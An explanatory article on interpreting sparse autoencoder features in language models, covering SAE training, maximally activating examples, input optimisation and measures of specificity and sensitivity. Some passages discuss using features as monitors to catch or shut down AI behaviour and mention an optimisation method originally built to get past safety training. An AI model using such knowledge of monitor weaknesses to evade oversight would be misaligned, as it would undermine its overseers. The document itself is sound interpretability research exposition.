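# Interpreting sparse autoencoder features: maximally activating inputs and effects on output logits

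## What is a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of many possible parts, only a few of which are present at any moment. Each part, called a feature, consists of a number that measures how strongly it is present and a fixed vector that it contributes to the sum. Researchers train SAEs because features are often easier to understand than the raw activity. To interpret a feature, they look at the text on which it is strongest and at how it affects the model's next prediction.

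### From text to a prediction

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts which token comes next. It first calculates a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If z_k is the logit of token k, the probability of that token is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of two tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same result, since only the differences between logits count.

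Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the residual-stream vector into logits.

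### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can record every neuron in such a network and silence or stimulate any of them. But individual neurons have no consistent relationship to what the network does, according to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from knowing that it is active on some token.

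One proposed cause is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, treats properties of the input as directions in the space of activations and defines superposition as the representation of more such properties than the space has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with two neurons and three properties. Each property has a direction of length one in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two. If only one property is present, with strength t, a reading along its own direction gives t, and a reading along either of the others gives −t/2, which a ReLU turns into zero. Any of the three properties can therefore be recovered from two numbers. But if all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the result is the same as if none were present. The scheme works only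 when properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and they seldom coincide. Each neuron also helps represent at least two properties.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that two properties stored at right angles, with no overlap, will each activate both neurons if the pair of directions is rotated by 45 degrees. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses a model with a single on-off neuron and data with four mutually exclusive properties, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts one token with certainty and must otherwise guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always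 guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training for prediction favours the polysemantic neuron. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of the rival causes contributes in a trained model.

The SAE approach needs only the weaker assumption that each activation vector is close to a sum of a few directions from a large set. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether a model is in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

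### The equations

Let x be the vector of neuron activations at one token. The SAE has more hidden units than x has entries, and it calculates the activations of all of them at once:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

It then rebuilds the original vector from them:

x ≈ b_d + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here W_e is the encoder matrix, with one row per hidden unit, and b_e holds one adjustable offset per unit. The vector b_d is a common baseline that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The number f_i is the activation of feature i and is never negative. The vector d_i, a column of the decoder matrix, is the feature's direction and has length one. Many papers, including one by Shi and colleagues, call the hidden units "latents" to leave open whether they match anything the model itself represents.

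A toy feature shows the arithmetic. Take an MLP with two neurons and an SAE feature whose direction and encoder row are both (0.6, 0.8), with all biases at zero. On the input x = (0.9, 1.2) the activation is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.54 + 0.96 = 1.5

and 1.5 times the direction is (0.9, 1.2), so this one feature rebuilds the input exactly. On the input (1.2, 0) the activation is 0.72, and the feature contributes (0.432, 0.576), which is well off. Other features would have to supply the difference. Whatever the whole set of features fails to supply is the reconstruction error.

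Training adjusts the matrices and biases so as to minimise, on average over a very large number of tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, a charge proportional to the total activation, with λ setting its weight. The penalty is what makes the problem solvable. With more directions than dimensions there are endless ways to write the same x as a sum, and the charge pushes the SAE towards sums in which most terms are zero. Fixing the length of the directions closes a loophole: Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, who used the same kind of loss, note that an SAE could otherwise lower its penalty by stretching the directions and shrinking the activations.

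The penalty also pushes activations below the values that would best reconstruct the input, as the toy feature shows. For the input (0.9, 1.2), the loss as a function of the activation f is (1.5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1.5 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at f = 1.4, although f = 1.5 would reconstruct the input perfectly. Later designs deal with this in various ways. Gated SAEs separate whether a feature fires from how strongly it fires, and penalise only the former; TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest activations; JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. The basic architecture has lasted, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, still write the encoder and decoder as Bricken and colleagues did.

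Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful methods for finding sparse sums. They chose the SAE partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover structure the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is one matrix followed by a ReLU, much like the first half of an MLP, so an MLP could plausibly pick out whatever the encoder can. This argument rests on the similarity between the two, and Shi and colleagues list testing it empirically as still open.

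### One feature, two vectors

In the toy feature, the encoder row and the direction are the same vector, but in most SAEs they are separate. The encoder row determines when the feature is active, and the direction determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026), which studies SAEs on the residual stream, therefore defines a feature as this pair of vectors, one that reads from the stream and one that writes into it.

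In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether the two vectors should be the same. Cunningham and colleagues tied them together because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as, or close to, the direction that defines it. Tying also halves the memory and removes any doubt about which vector to interpret. It did not reduce performance on residual streams, but it did somewhat on MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues, working on MLP activations, left the two vectors free and found that they diverged during training.

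The reason is interference between features, which an example with two neurons can show. Suppose the SAE has a second feature with direction (1, 0), and only this feature is present, at strength 1.2. The input is then (1.2, 0), and the toy feature, with its encoder row of (0.6, 0.8), activates at 0.72 even though it is absent from the input. An encoder row of (0, 1.25) would give 0 on that input and still give 1.5 on (0.9, 1.2), so it detects the toy feature better despite pointing in a different direction from it. Bricken and colleagues saw this among three features for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. The features had similar directions, but their encoder rows were further apart, which helps to keep one from firing in place of another.

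In a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, described training an SAE on the MLP of a different, openly available one-layer model. The main results held up, and the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder row and its direction was only 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. (The improved encoder row in the two-neuron example has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the toy feature's direction.) The 0.5 median is specific to that SAE, and Liu and Deng report high alignment between the two vectors in SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

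A feature's encoder and decoder can also be mismatched. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a TopK SAE can learn a decoder direction that matches a known target almost perfectly, while the feature itself rarely activates because the TopK step usually selects another feature instead. Someone who compared only the directions would count the target as found. The distinction matters for interpretation generally, because a search for inputs that activate a feature depends on its encoder, while the feature affects the model's output through its decoder.

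### Anthropic's 2023 model and its dictionaries

The features that Anthropic published in October 2023 come from a deliberately tiny transformer with one layer, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. A model this size produces poor text, but training it for a very long time takes little compute. Because no layers follow the MLP, a feature's effect on the logits is close to a simple multiple of its activation. The main reason for caution is that later layers in a deeper model can transform, cancel or not use a feature's output. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the near-linear structure of their model might make their results less likely to carry over.

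The training data for the SAEs came from running the transformer on 40 million excerpts and recording the MLP activation vectors after the ReLU at 250 tokens in each. Training used just over 8 billion of these vectors. The SAEs, also called dictionaries, range from 512 features (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). Most of the detailed analysis concerns a run called A/1, which has 4,096 features.

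A feature's name gives its transformer, its SAE run and its number within that run. For example, A/1/3450, which responds to Arabic script, is feature 3450 from run 1 on transformer A. Runs A/0 to A/5 share one penalty weight and grow in size, with 512 features in A/0, 4,096 in A/1, 16,384 in A/2 and 131,072 in A/5. Names like A/neurons/489 refer to neurons of the transformer itself. Features beginning with "B" come from a second transformer with the same design and training data but a different random starting point, used to check whether the same features would appear again.

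Some hidden units in these dictionaries are of no use. Of the 4,096 in A/1, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. Both groups were excluded from the analyses. The dictionaries' reconstruction of the MLP's activations is good but incomplete. Replacing the activations with A/1's reconstruction preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and using A/5's preserved 94.5%.

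These numbers are small by later standards. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of which are ever active.

### Why the output is separate evidence

The training loss does not use the model's predictions. The SAE learns to reconstruct activation vectors without access to the matrices that come after the MLP's neurons, the logits or the actual next token. A feature could therefore capture a regularity of the text that shows up in the activations but has no effect on what the model does.

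In the 2023 model, the MLP's second matrix maps 512 numbers to 128, so it sends at least 384 independent directions to zero. A feature whose direction lay entirely in the space they span could fire on a coherent set of inputs and have no effect on the output, even though learning it would reduce the squared-error loss.

Bricken and colleagues also ran a control to separate structure in the data from structure in the model. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained transformer, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The researchers could make little sense of most of the others. The single-token features seem clear when judged by their inputs alone, even though the shuffled model has learned nothing, so a clear pattern of inputs is weak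 evidence that a model uses a feature.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without using the model's output, so researchers can check their interpretation of a feature against its effects on that output. They calculate how much the feature raises or lowers each token's logit (its logit weights), set its activation to zero (ablation), or hold it at a high value while the model writes (pinning). If a feature that fires on Arabic script also raises the probability of Arabic characters, the agreement supports the interpretation.

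In at least one case, an SAE has learned many features for structure that the model barely uses. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 features near one direction along which the activations varied a great deal. Replacing the model's values along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output. The study proposes end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to keep the model's predictions similar when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A version also trained to match the activations of later layers had only two features near that direction. However, because the loss of an end-to-end SAE already includes the model's output, a sensible effect on the logits is no longer independent evidence for an interpretation of a feature.

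## How are the inputs that most activate a feature found?

Researchers usually search existing text. They run the language model over a large sample, calculate every feature's activation at every token, and keep the passages where each feature activated most strongly. These passages are the feature's maximally activating examples. Two newer methods construct inputs instead. One adjusts a piece of text until the feature activates strongly, and the other tries every token in the vocabulary in a short template.

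### Searching a corpus

The search needs the model, a trained SAE and a body of text, or corpus. In outline:

```
for each feature i:
    best[i] = empty list;  count[i] = 0

for each text in the corpus:
    x = model activations at the SAE's layer, one vector per token
    for each sampled token position t:
        f = ReLU(W_e (x[t] - b_d) + b_e)       # every feature at once
        for each feature i with f[i] > 0:
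            count[i] = count[i] + 1
            add (f[i], text, t) to best[i]
            if best[i] has more than K entries, drop the lowest

density[i] = count[i] / number of tokens sampled
```

K is the number of examples to keep per feature. The model only has to run up to the SAE's layer, because later layers don't affect f.

One pass over the text is enough for all features because the encoder calculates their activations together. For A/1, the encoder multiplies a 4,096 × 512 matrix by the activation vector, which takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token. Running the model takes the same amount of computation however many features the SAE has. Updating the lists adds little, since few features are active on any one token. The results also take up little space, because keeping 20 examples per feature leaves at most 81,920 excerpts from the whole corpus. But someone who wants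 to interpret a single feature still has to run the model over all of the text.

Bricken and colleagues searched 100 million tokens of the Pile, taking only 10 from each context (the text the model reads at once). The sample therefore covers 10 million contexts, and no context can supply more than 10 of a feature's examples.

### Reading a feature page

Anthropic's feature pages show each selected token with four tokens on either side. An orange background marks the tokens on which the feature is active, and coloured underlines show how the model's predictions change when the feature is set to zero.

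A highlight shows where the feature was active, but the text that caused the activation may be elsewhere. The activation can depend on anything in the context up to that token, including text outside the nine tokens on display. A highlighted token can also be only part of a letter. The model's tokeniser splits many Arabic letters into two tokens, and the Arabic-script feature A/1/3450 typically fires only on the second.

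A histogram of the feature's activations appears next to the examples. It shows how many tokens fell at each activation level, and so whether the strongest examples are typical or exceptional. The page also groups examples by activation interval, so that readers can see weaker ones. The feature's density is the fraction of sampled tokens on which its activation was above zero.

The page also lists the single tokens whose logits the feature raises most and those whose logits it lowers most. These two lists are easy to mistake for inputs. On Neuronpedia, a public database of features, one feature of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has the automatically written label "HTML and CSS elements and their attributes". The tokens whose logits it raises most include "mobil", "temporarily" and "Ray", all by very small amounts.

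Neuronpedia is the usual place to look up features of openly available models. Its *Introduction* describes it as an open-source platform for interpretability research, and its search covers more than 50 million features and other vectors. Most of its SAE features have a page modelled on Anthropic's. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, visitors can also enter their own text to see how strongly a feature activates. This is a quick way to check a guess based on the top examples. Visitors can also search for the features most active on a given piece of text.

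### Features that rarely or never fire

Features in Anthropic's dictionaries are typically active on between one in a million and one in a thousand tokens, so a sample of 100 million tokens contains between 100 and 100,000 activations of a typical feature. Some features in other SAEs are far more common. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features that are active on more than 10% of tokens.

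The 168 features of A/1 that never fired have no examples. Researchers call them dead, though the search only shows that they fire very rarely. If activations were independent across tokens, a feature with density ρ would have a probability of about exp(−ρN) of never firing in N tokens. With N at 100 million, that probability is 5% for a density of three in 100 million, so a dead feature probably has a density below that.

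Bricken and colleagues had already tried to revive dead features during training. Four times, they identified the hidden units that had not fired in the previous 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million activation vectors, and reset them to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

A/1's 292 "ultralow density" features, which fired on fewer than one token in a million, seem to be a different group rather than the rare end of the normal range. On a logarithmic scale, the feature densities of many dictionaries had two distinct peaks. In a run called A/16, the peaks were near one token in 100,000 and one in ten million. The researchers' informal impression was that almost all the features in the higher-density peak were interpretable and almost none in the lower-density peak were. In large dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty, the two groups overlap in density, but they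 can be separated by also considering each feature's encoder bias and how closely its encoder row matches its direction.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that the ultralow group is probably an artefact of SAE training, but Neel Nanda's replication suggests otherwise. Nanda found no dead features, but more than half of the SAE's features were in an ultralow cluster. Nearly all of these had the same encoder row, although their decoder directions differed, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The same encoder direction appeared with different random seeds, which suggested to Nanda that it reflects something real in the model, though Nanda could not work out what. An SAE trained to be orthogonal to that direction formed another such cluster around a new direction. The two groups may not be the same phenomenon, since Nanda's cutoff was one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the one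 used for A/1.

### What the corpus leaves out

A search can only return text from its corpus, and the corpora used for feature pages vary widely in size and kind. The last column of this table shows how many activations to expect from a feature that fires on one token in a million.

| Feature pages | Text searched | Tokens | Expected activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, A/1 | The Pile | 100 million | 100 |
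| Neuronpedia, Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama, a general text collection | 3.1 million (24,576 prompts of 128) | 3 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 4.7 million (36,864 prompts of 128) | 5 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 3 27B | Chat data | 122 million (238,145 prompts of 512) | 122 |

If activations were independent, a feature that fires on one token in a million would have about a 4% chance of never appearing in a sample of 3.1 million tokens, and one that fires on one token in ten million would have a 73% chance. The real chances are higher because activations cluster. A feature for DNA sequences may fire dozens of times in one document and not at all in the next thousand. The Llama sample has only 24,576 separate texts, compared with 10 million contexts in Anthropic's.

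Even a feature that does appear may have few examples to choose from. Neuronpedia lists one that strongly raises the logits of "dashboard" and its variants and is active on 0.003% of the tokens in a 3.1-million-token sample of the Pile, or roughly 94 tokens. If many of these come from similar documents, the top examples will make the feature look more uniform than it is.

Prompt length also limits which inputs are found. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a listed context size of 1,024 tokens, but the prompts for its feature pages are 128 tokens long, so the search would miss a feature that depends on something several hundred tokens earlier in a document. The type of text matters too, since a feature that responds to how users phrase requests will have more matches in chat data than in web pages.

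A larger corpus does not necessarily show which property a feature responds to when two properties of the text tend to occur together. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) gives the example of a concept that appears mostly in one language in the corpus. The top examples would then be the same whether the feature responds to the concept or to the language. To find out which, someone has to write an input that has one property without the other.

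### Constructing an input by optimisation

Researchers who study image models have long generated inputs that strongly activate a neuron automatically. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a procedure that starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Because the optimiser changes only what raises the activation, the method can separate what causes a neuron to fire from what merely tends to accompany it. Without further constraints, it produces noisy patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't resemble anything in a real photograph. It also tends to give one extreme example, whereas a dataset contains varied examples at every level of activation.

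Natural images are also at least as useful to people as synthetic ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants images that strongly or weakly activate a unit and asked them which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. With natural images, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic images did not give better results for any of the models.

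Text is harder to optimise than images because tokens can't be changed by small amounts, as pixels can. Researchers can instead make small adjustments to the embedding, the vector a language model looks up for each token. But the adjusted vector usually doesn't match any actual token, and replacing it with the nearest one that does can lose most of the activation.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method first developed to find prompts that get past a model's safety training, avoids this by swapping whole tokens. Suppose g is the gradient of the feature's activation with respect to the embedding at some position, and w_a and w_b are the embeddings of the present token and a possible replacement. The predicted effect of the swap is then

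change in activation ≈ g · (w_b − w_a)

One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The algorithm tries a sample of the most promising swaps, keeps the best, and starts again.

The estimate is poor because a gradient describes small changes and a swap is a large one. When Cardoso and colleagues tested it on SAE features, swaps ranked near the top were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those ranked lower, though the top ranks contained more of the very large gains. Searches that swap one token at a time also get stuck. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) give the example of words made of two tokens, where changing either token alone gives nonsense and may not raise the activation, even if changing both would give a better prompt.

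Thompson and colleagues also added a penalty for unnatural text. For a prompt t of n tokens, their algorithm maximises

f(t) − (λ/n) Σ_i H_i

where f(t) is the activation and H_i is large when a language model finds token i surprising. They kept several prompts going at once, each with a different λ, to get a range from fluent to strongly activating.

The main example is a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model, that responds to phrases such as "for example". The algorithm found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie for example", which a corpus search would be unlikely to turn up. The results were erratic. Over 60 runs from different starting prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The advantage over a corpus search also shrank when the text had to be natural. In a test on random directions in the residual stream, a search of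 100 million tokens did slightly better than the algorithm when the algorithm's prompts had to be about as fluent as ordinary text.

Later work has made the method more reliable for SAE features. ADAPT, an algorithm by Cardoso and colleagues, first builds several groups of promising prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves the prompts by swapping tokens while keeping the groups distinct. In a test on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 70% of the features, and a higher activation than Thompson and colleagues' algorithm on 79%. ADAPT can also search for text that activates two features together. Given one feature for the Marvel films and one for magnets, it produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character).

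Each run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, runs for all 16,384 features of one SAE would take 15 days, so optimisation makes sense mainly for a few features that someone already has reason to study.

### Trying every token in a short template

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, as part of an AI agent that interprets both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. The method fills the blank in a template, such as "The" followed by a blank, with each token in the vocabulary in turn. The basic template is only the marker that opens a text, followed by the blank. Gemma 2 2B has 255,994 usable tokens, so a full scan with this two-position template processes 511,988 token positions. If the results are uninformative, the agent can choose a different template and scan again.

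In a trial on 100 features, 95 needed only the first scan. The other five needed 29 more between them, totalling 8.27 million positions. Spread over all 100 features, that gives an average of 0.59 million positions to study one feature, against 4.72 million for the corpus pass behind Neuronpedia's pages for the same model. But the first scan is the only part that the features shared. For all 100 together, probing processed 8.79 million positions, 86% more than the corpus pass. At the average rate, the two break even at about 50 features. (These counts leave out the language-model calls that the agent makes while it interprets the results.)

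To compare the quality of the evidence, Liu and colleagues had the agent write an interpretation from each source and refine it. A language model then wrote prompts that should activate the feature if the interpretation was correct, and near misses that should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates. Interpretations that began with corpus examples scored 82.1% before refinement and 91.4% after, while those that began with probing scored 72.7% before and 88.5% after.

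The remaining gap comes entirely from the prompts that were supposed to activate the feature. They succeeded 84.8% of the time with probing and 91.6% with corpus examples. Probing did slightly better on the near misses, with 92.6% compared to 91.2%. Its lower success rate on the activating prompts is probably because some features need more context than a single token provides. For example, none of the 255,994 tokens activated one layer 18 feature on its own, but 39 of them did when the agent put "Despite" in front, including "soundness" and "flawless".

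Probing can also find inputs that are missing from the corpus examples. For another feature at layer 18, Neuronpedia had 45 examples, most of them centred on the English word "the". The scan found 22 activating tokens that appeared in none of them, including "InThe", "inthe" and the Italian "nel" and "nella", which mean "in the". The agent's most specific interpretation was that the feature activates on Italian words of this kind, and it got a perfect input score even though most of the corpus examples were English. The score tests only whether the inputs an interpretation describes activate the feature and similar ones do not, so an interpretation that covers a small part of what activates a feature can score 100%.

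## Why are the strongest examples not enough?

A list of maximally activating examples shows only the top of a feature's activation range, and the text there can be quite different from the text lower down. Suppose a feature reaches an activation of 10 on legal contracts and 4 on recipes. Its 20 strongest examples will all be contracts, even if it activates on recipes a hundred times as often, and a reader will take it for a contract feature. The list also omits text that doesn't activate the feature, so a reader can't tell whether some contracts fail to activate it.

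### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how convincing such a list can be. BERT is a language model from Google. The version they studied turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. Then they read the ten sentences from each collection that activated a given neuron most.

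Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three text collections. On Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they opened with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. The rate for directions chosen at random in the 768-dimensional space was similar to that for neurons, at 82%. As with the features of Anthropic's shuffled model, a clear pattern did not mean that a direction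 had any special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the collections, which occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different region in each collection. Those from the same collection resemble one another because BERT places similar sentences close together. Some patterns may also have come from the annotators, who varied widely in how many they found.

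A mixed corpus would not have solved the problem. The ranges of the top ten activations from two collections overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more than any from the other, so a combined top-ten list would have left out the weaker pattern.

SAE features are inactive on most tokens, unlike BERT's neurons, so the effect may not be the same size in SAE features. But Bricken and colleagues give a similar warning about neurons in general, that many appear to have one meaning in their top examples but have several when weaker activations are included.

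### Sampling the whole range

For their evaluation, Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. An annotator then judged separately how well the examples from each interval fit the interpretation of the whole feature. Examples from stronger intervals fit better than those from weaker ones. For the contract neuron, the recipes would fall in the fifth interval from the bottom.

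Equal intervals work badly when one of a feature's activations is far larger than the rest. If the feature reaches 50 on one token and stays below 5 on all the others, nearly every activation falls into the lowest two intervals. Zhang and Wang avoid this by sorting a feature's activations into low, medium and high groups by rank. A language model receives an explanation of the feature and one example from each group, and has to order the three examples by activation strength, which random guessing would get right one time in six.

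In a test on 80 synthetic features, each correct explanation was paired with a wrong one that swapped the high and medium activations. The ranking method scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. A method based on equal intervals did so for 67, and methods that only check whether the feature fires did so for at most 22. In more than 600 SAEs, 61.8% of rankings were exactly right for the features with the largest share of total activation, compared with 64.1% for the rest.

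Sampling by interval shows what a feature responds to at each activation level, but not how much each level contributes to the feature's total activation. A weighted histogram shows this by multiplying the count at each level by the activation at that level. Suppose the contract neuron fires on 100 contract tokens with an average activation of 10, and on 10,000 recipe tokens with an average activation of 4. Contracts then supply 1,000 units of activation and recipes supply 40,000, so about 98% of the total comes from text that never appears in the top examples.

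Weighting by activation can also support an interpretation. Arabic makes up only a quarter of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature A/1/3450 is barely active, but it accounts for most of the feature's total activation. Anthropic applied the same idea in a later evaluation, described in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. There, each test result is weighted by the feature's activation as a fraction of its maximum.

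### Specificity and sensitivity

An interpretation can fail in two ways. Specificity is the share of a feature's activations on which the concept is present. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. In machine learning the usual names are precision and recall. Here are invented counts for a feature in a sample of one million tokens:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
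|---|---|---|---|
| Activation above 5 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Activation between 0 and 5 | 205 | 695 | 900 |
| Feature inactive | 900 | 998,100 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | 998,800 | 1,000,000 |

The 20 strongest examples all come from the top row, where specificity is 95%, but specificity over all 1,000 activations is 30%. If the average activation is 8 in the top row and 1 in the row below, the feature's total activation is 1,700. Of that, 965 falls on tokens where the concept is present, so specificity weighted by activation is 57%.

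The feature activates on 300 of the 1,200 relevant tokens, so its sensitivity is 25%. The top examples contain almost no information about sensitivity because the 900 missed tokens can't appear in any list of activating examples. The list would be the same whether the feature missed no tokens or 90,000.

(Medical statisticians use "specificity" for something else: the share of cases without a condition that a test correctly passes over. By that definition this feature would score 99.9%, as would almost any feature that rarely fires.)

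### The dispute over the "code error" feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested the specificity of four Claude 3 Sonnet features that seemed easy to interpret. The features were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each one, they took about 1,000 activations and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the interpretation. Text with strong activations always matched well, but the match got worse as activations weakened.

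Many of the weaker activations were still on related text. The bridge feature, for example, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is. They also suggest that the SAE might separate features imperfectly, or that the interpretation might be slightly wrong. They add that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without much increase in reconstruction error.

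*Scaling Monosemanticity* interprets feature 1M/1013764 as representing errors in code. The feature fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. Pinning it at a high value on correct code made the model write a false error message. Pinning it at a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug.

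*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objects to naming features after their top examples. Its author estimated from Anthropic's graph that the bridge feature's name fits fewer than 10% of its activations, and pointed out that, at the median activation, Claude 3 Opus had rated the text irrelevant to the bridge. The author argued that the code-error feature also fires on many things that aren't code errors. An alarm that shut down an AI whenever this feature fired would go off far too often, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors. In the table above, raising the threshold from 0 to 5 improves specificity from 30% to 95% but cuts sensitivity from 25% to 8%.

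The post gives no count for the code-error feature, so the size of the problem there is unclear. But even for the feature's strongest activations, the name fits only loosely. Several of the published examples are code that someone apparently wrote to fail on purpose, including a function called "thisFunctionCrashes", so an alarm that used this feature to catch accidental bugs would go off on them too.

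In the comments, a former collaborator of the author agreed that nobody should interpret a feature from its maximum alone, but said that the size of an activation matters. Removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Templeton and colleagues likewise find it encouraging that specificity is high where activations have the most impact. The argument is sound for the near-linear one-layer model, but Bricken and colleagues concede that it is not conclusive for deeper ones. Weak activations can also be so numerous that they outweigh strong ones in total, as they do for the contract neuron.

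The reply works well as a defence of steering. Templeton and colleagues pinned the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, far above the range in which its meaning is in doubt. The reply is a much weaker defence of monitoring, where every weak activation on unrelated text is a possible false alarm. Ablation is a harder case because it also removes a feature's weak activations. The commenter warned that this could damage other computations that use them.

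Later tests did not support using SAEs for monitoring. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs were worse at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan, 2025) found that SAE-based classifiers sometimes beat simpler ones on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler classifiers brought no consistent improvement.

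### Measuring sensitivity

Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity because it requires an unbiased sample of text that contains the concept. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check, finding that the bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

Two months later, Turner, Jermyn and Batson of Anthropic published a larger test in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant 160,000 excerpts were to each of the four concepts, on a scale from 0 to 10. Too few excerpts were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three features mostly did not fire anywhere in an excerpt, even when the concept was highly relevant. The brain sciences feature, for instance, did not fire at all in a passage about nerve fibre growth that Claude had rated 10.

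Other features often fired where these three did not. One of them, which responds to the history of tourist attractions, was active in every excerpt rated 9 or 10 for tourist attractions, so it was more sensitive to the concept than the tourist attractions feature itself. Turner and colleagues concluded that several features may represent a concept together, though they could not explain all the missed excerpts this way.

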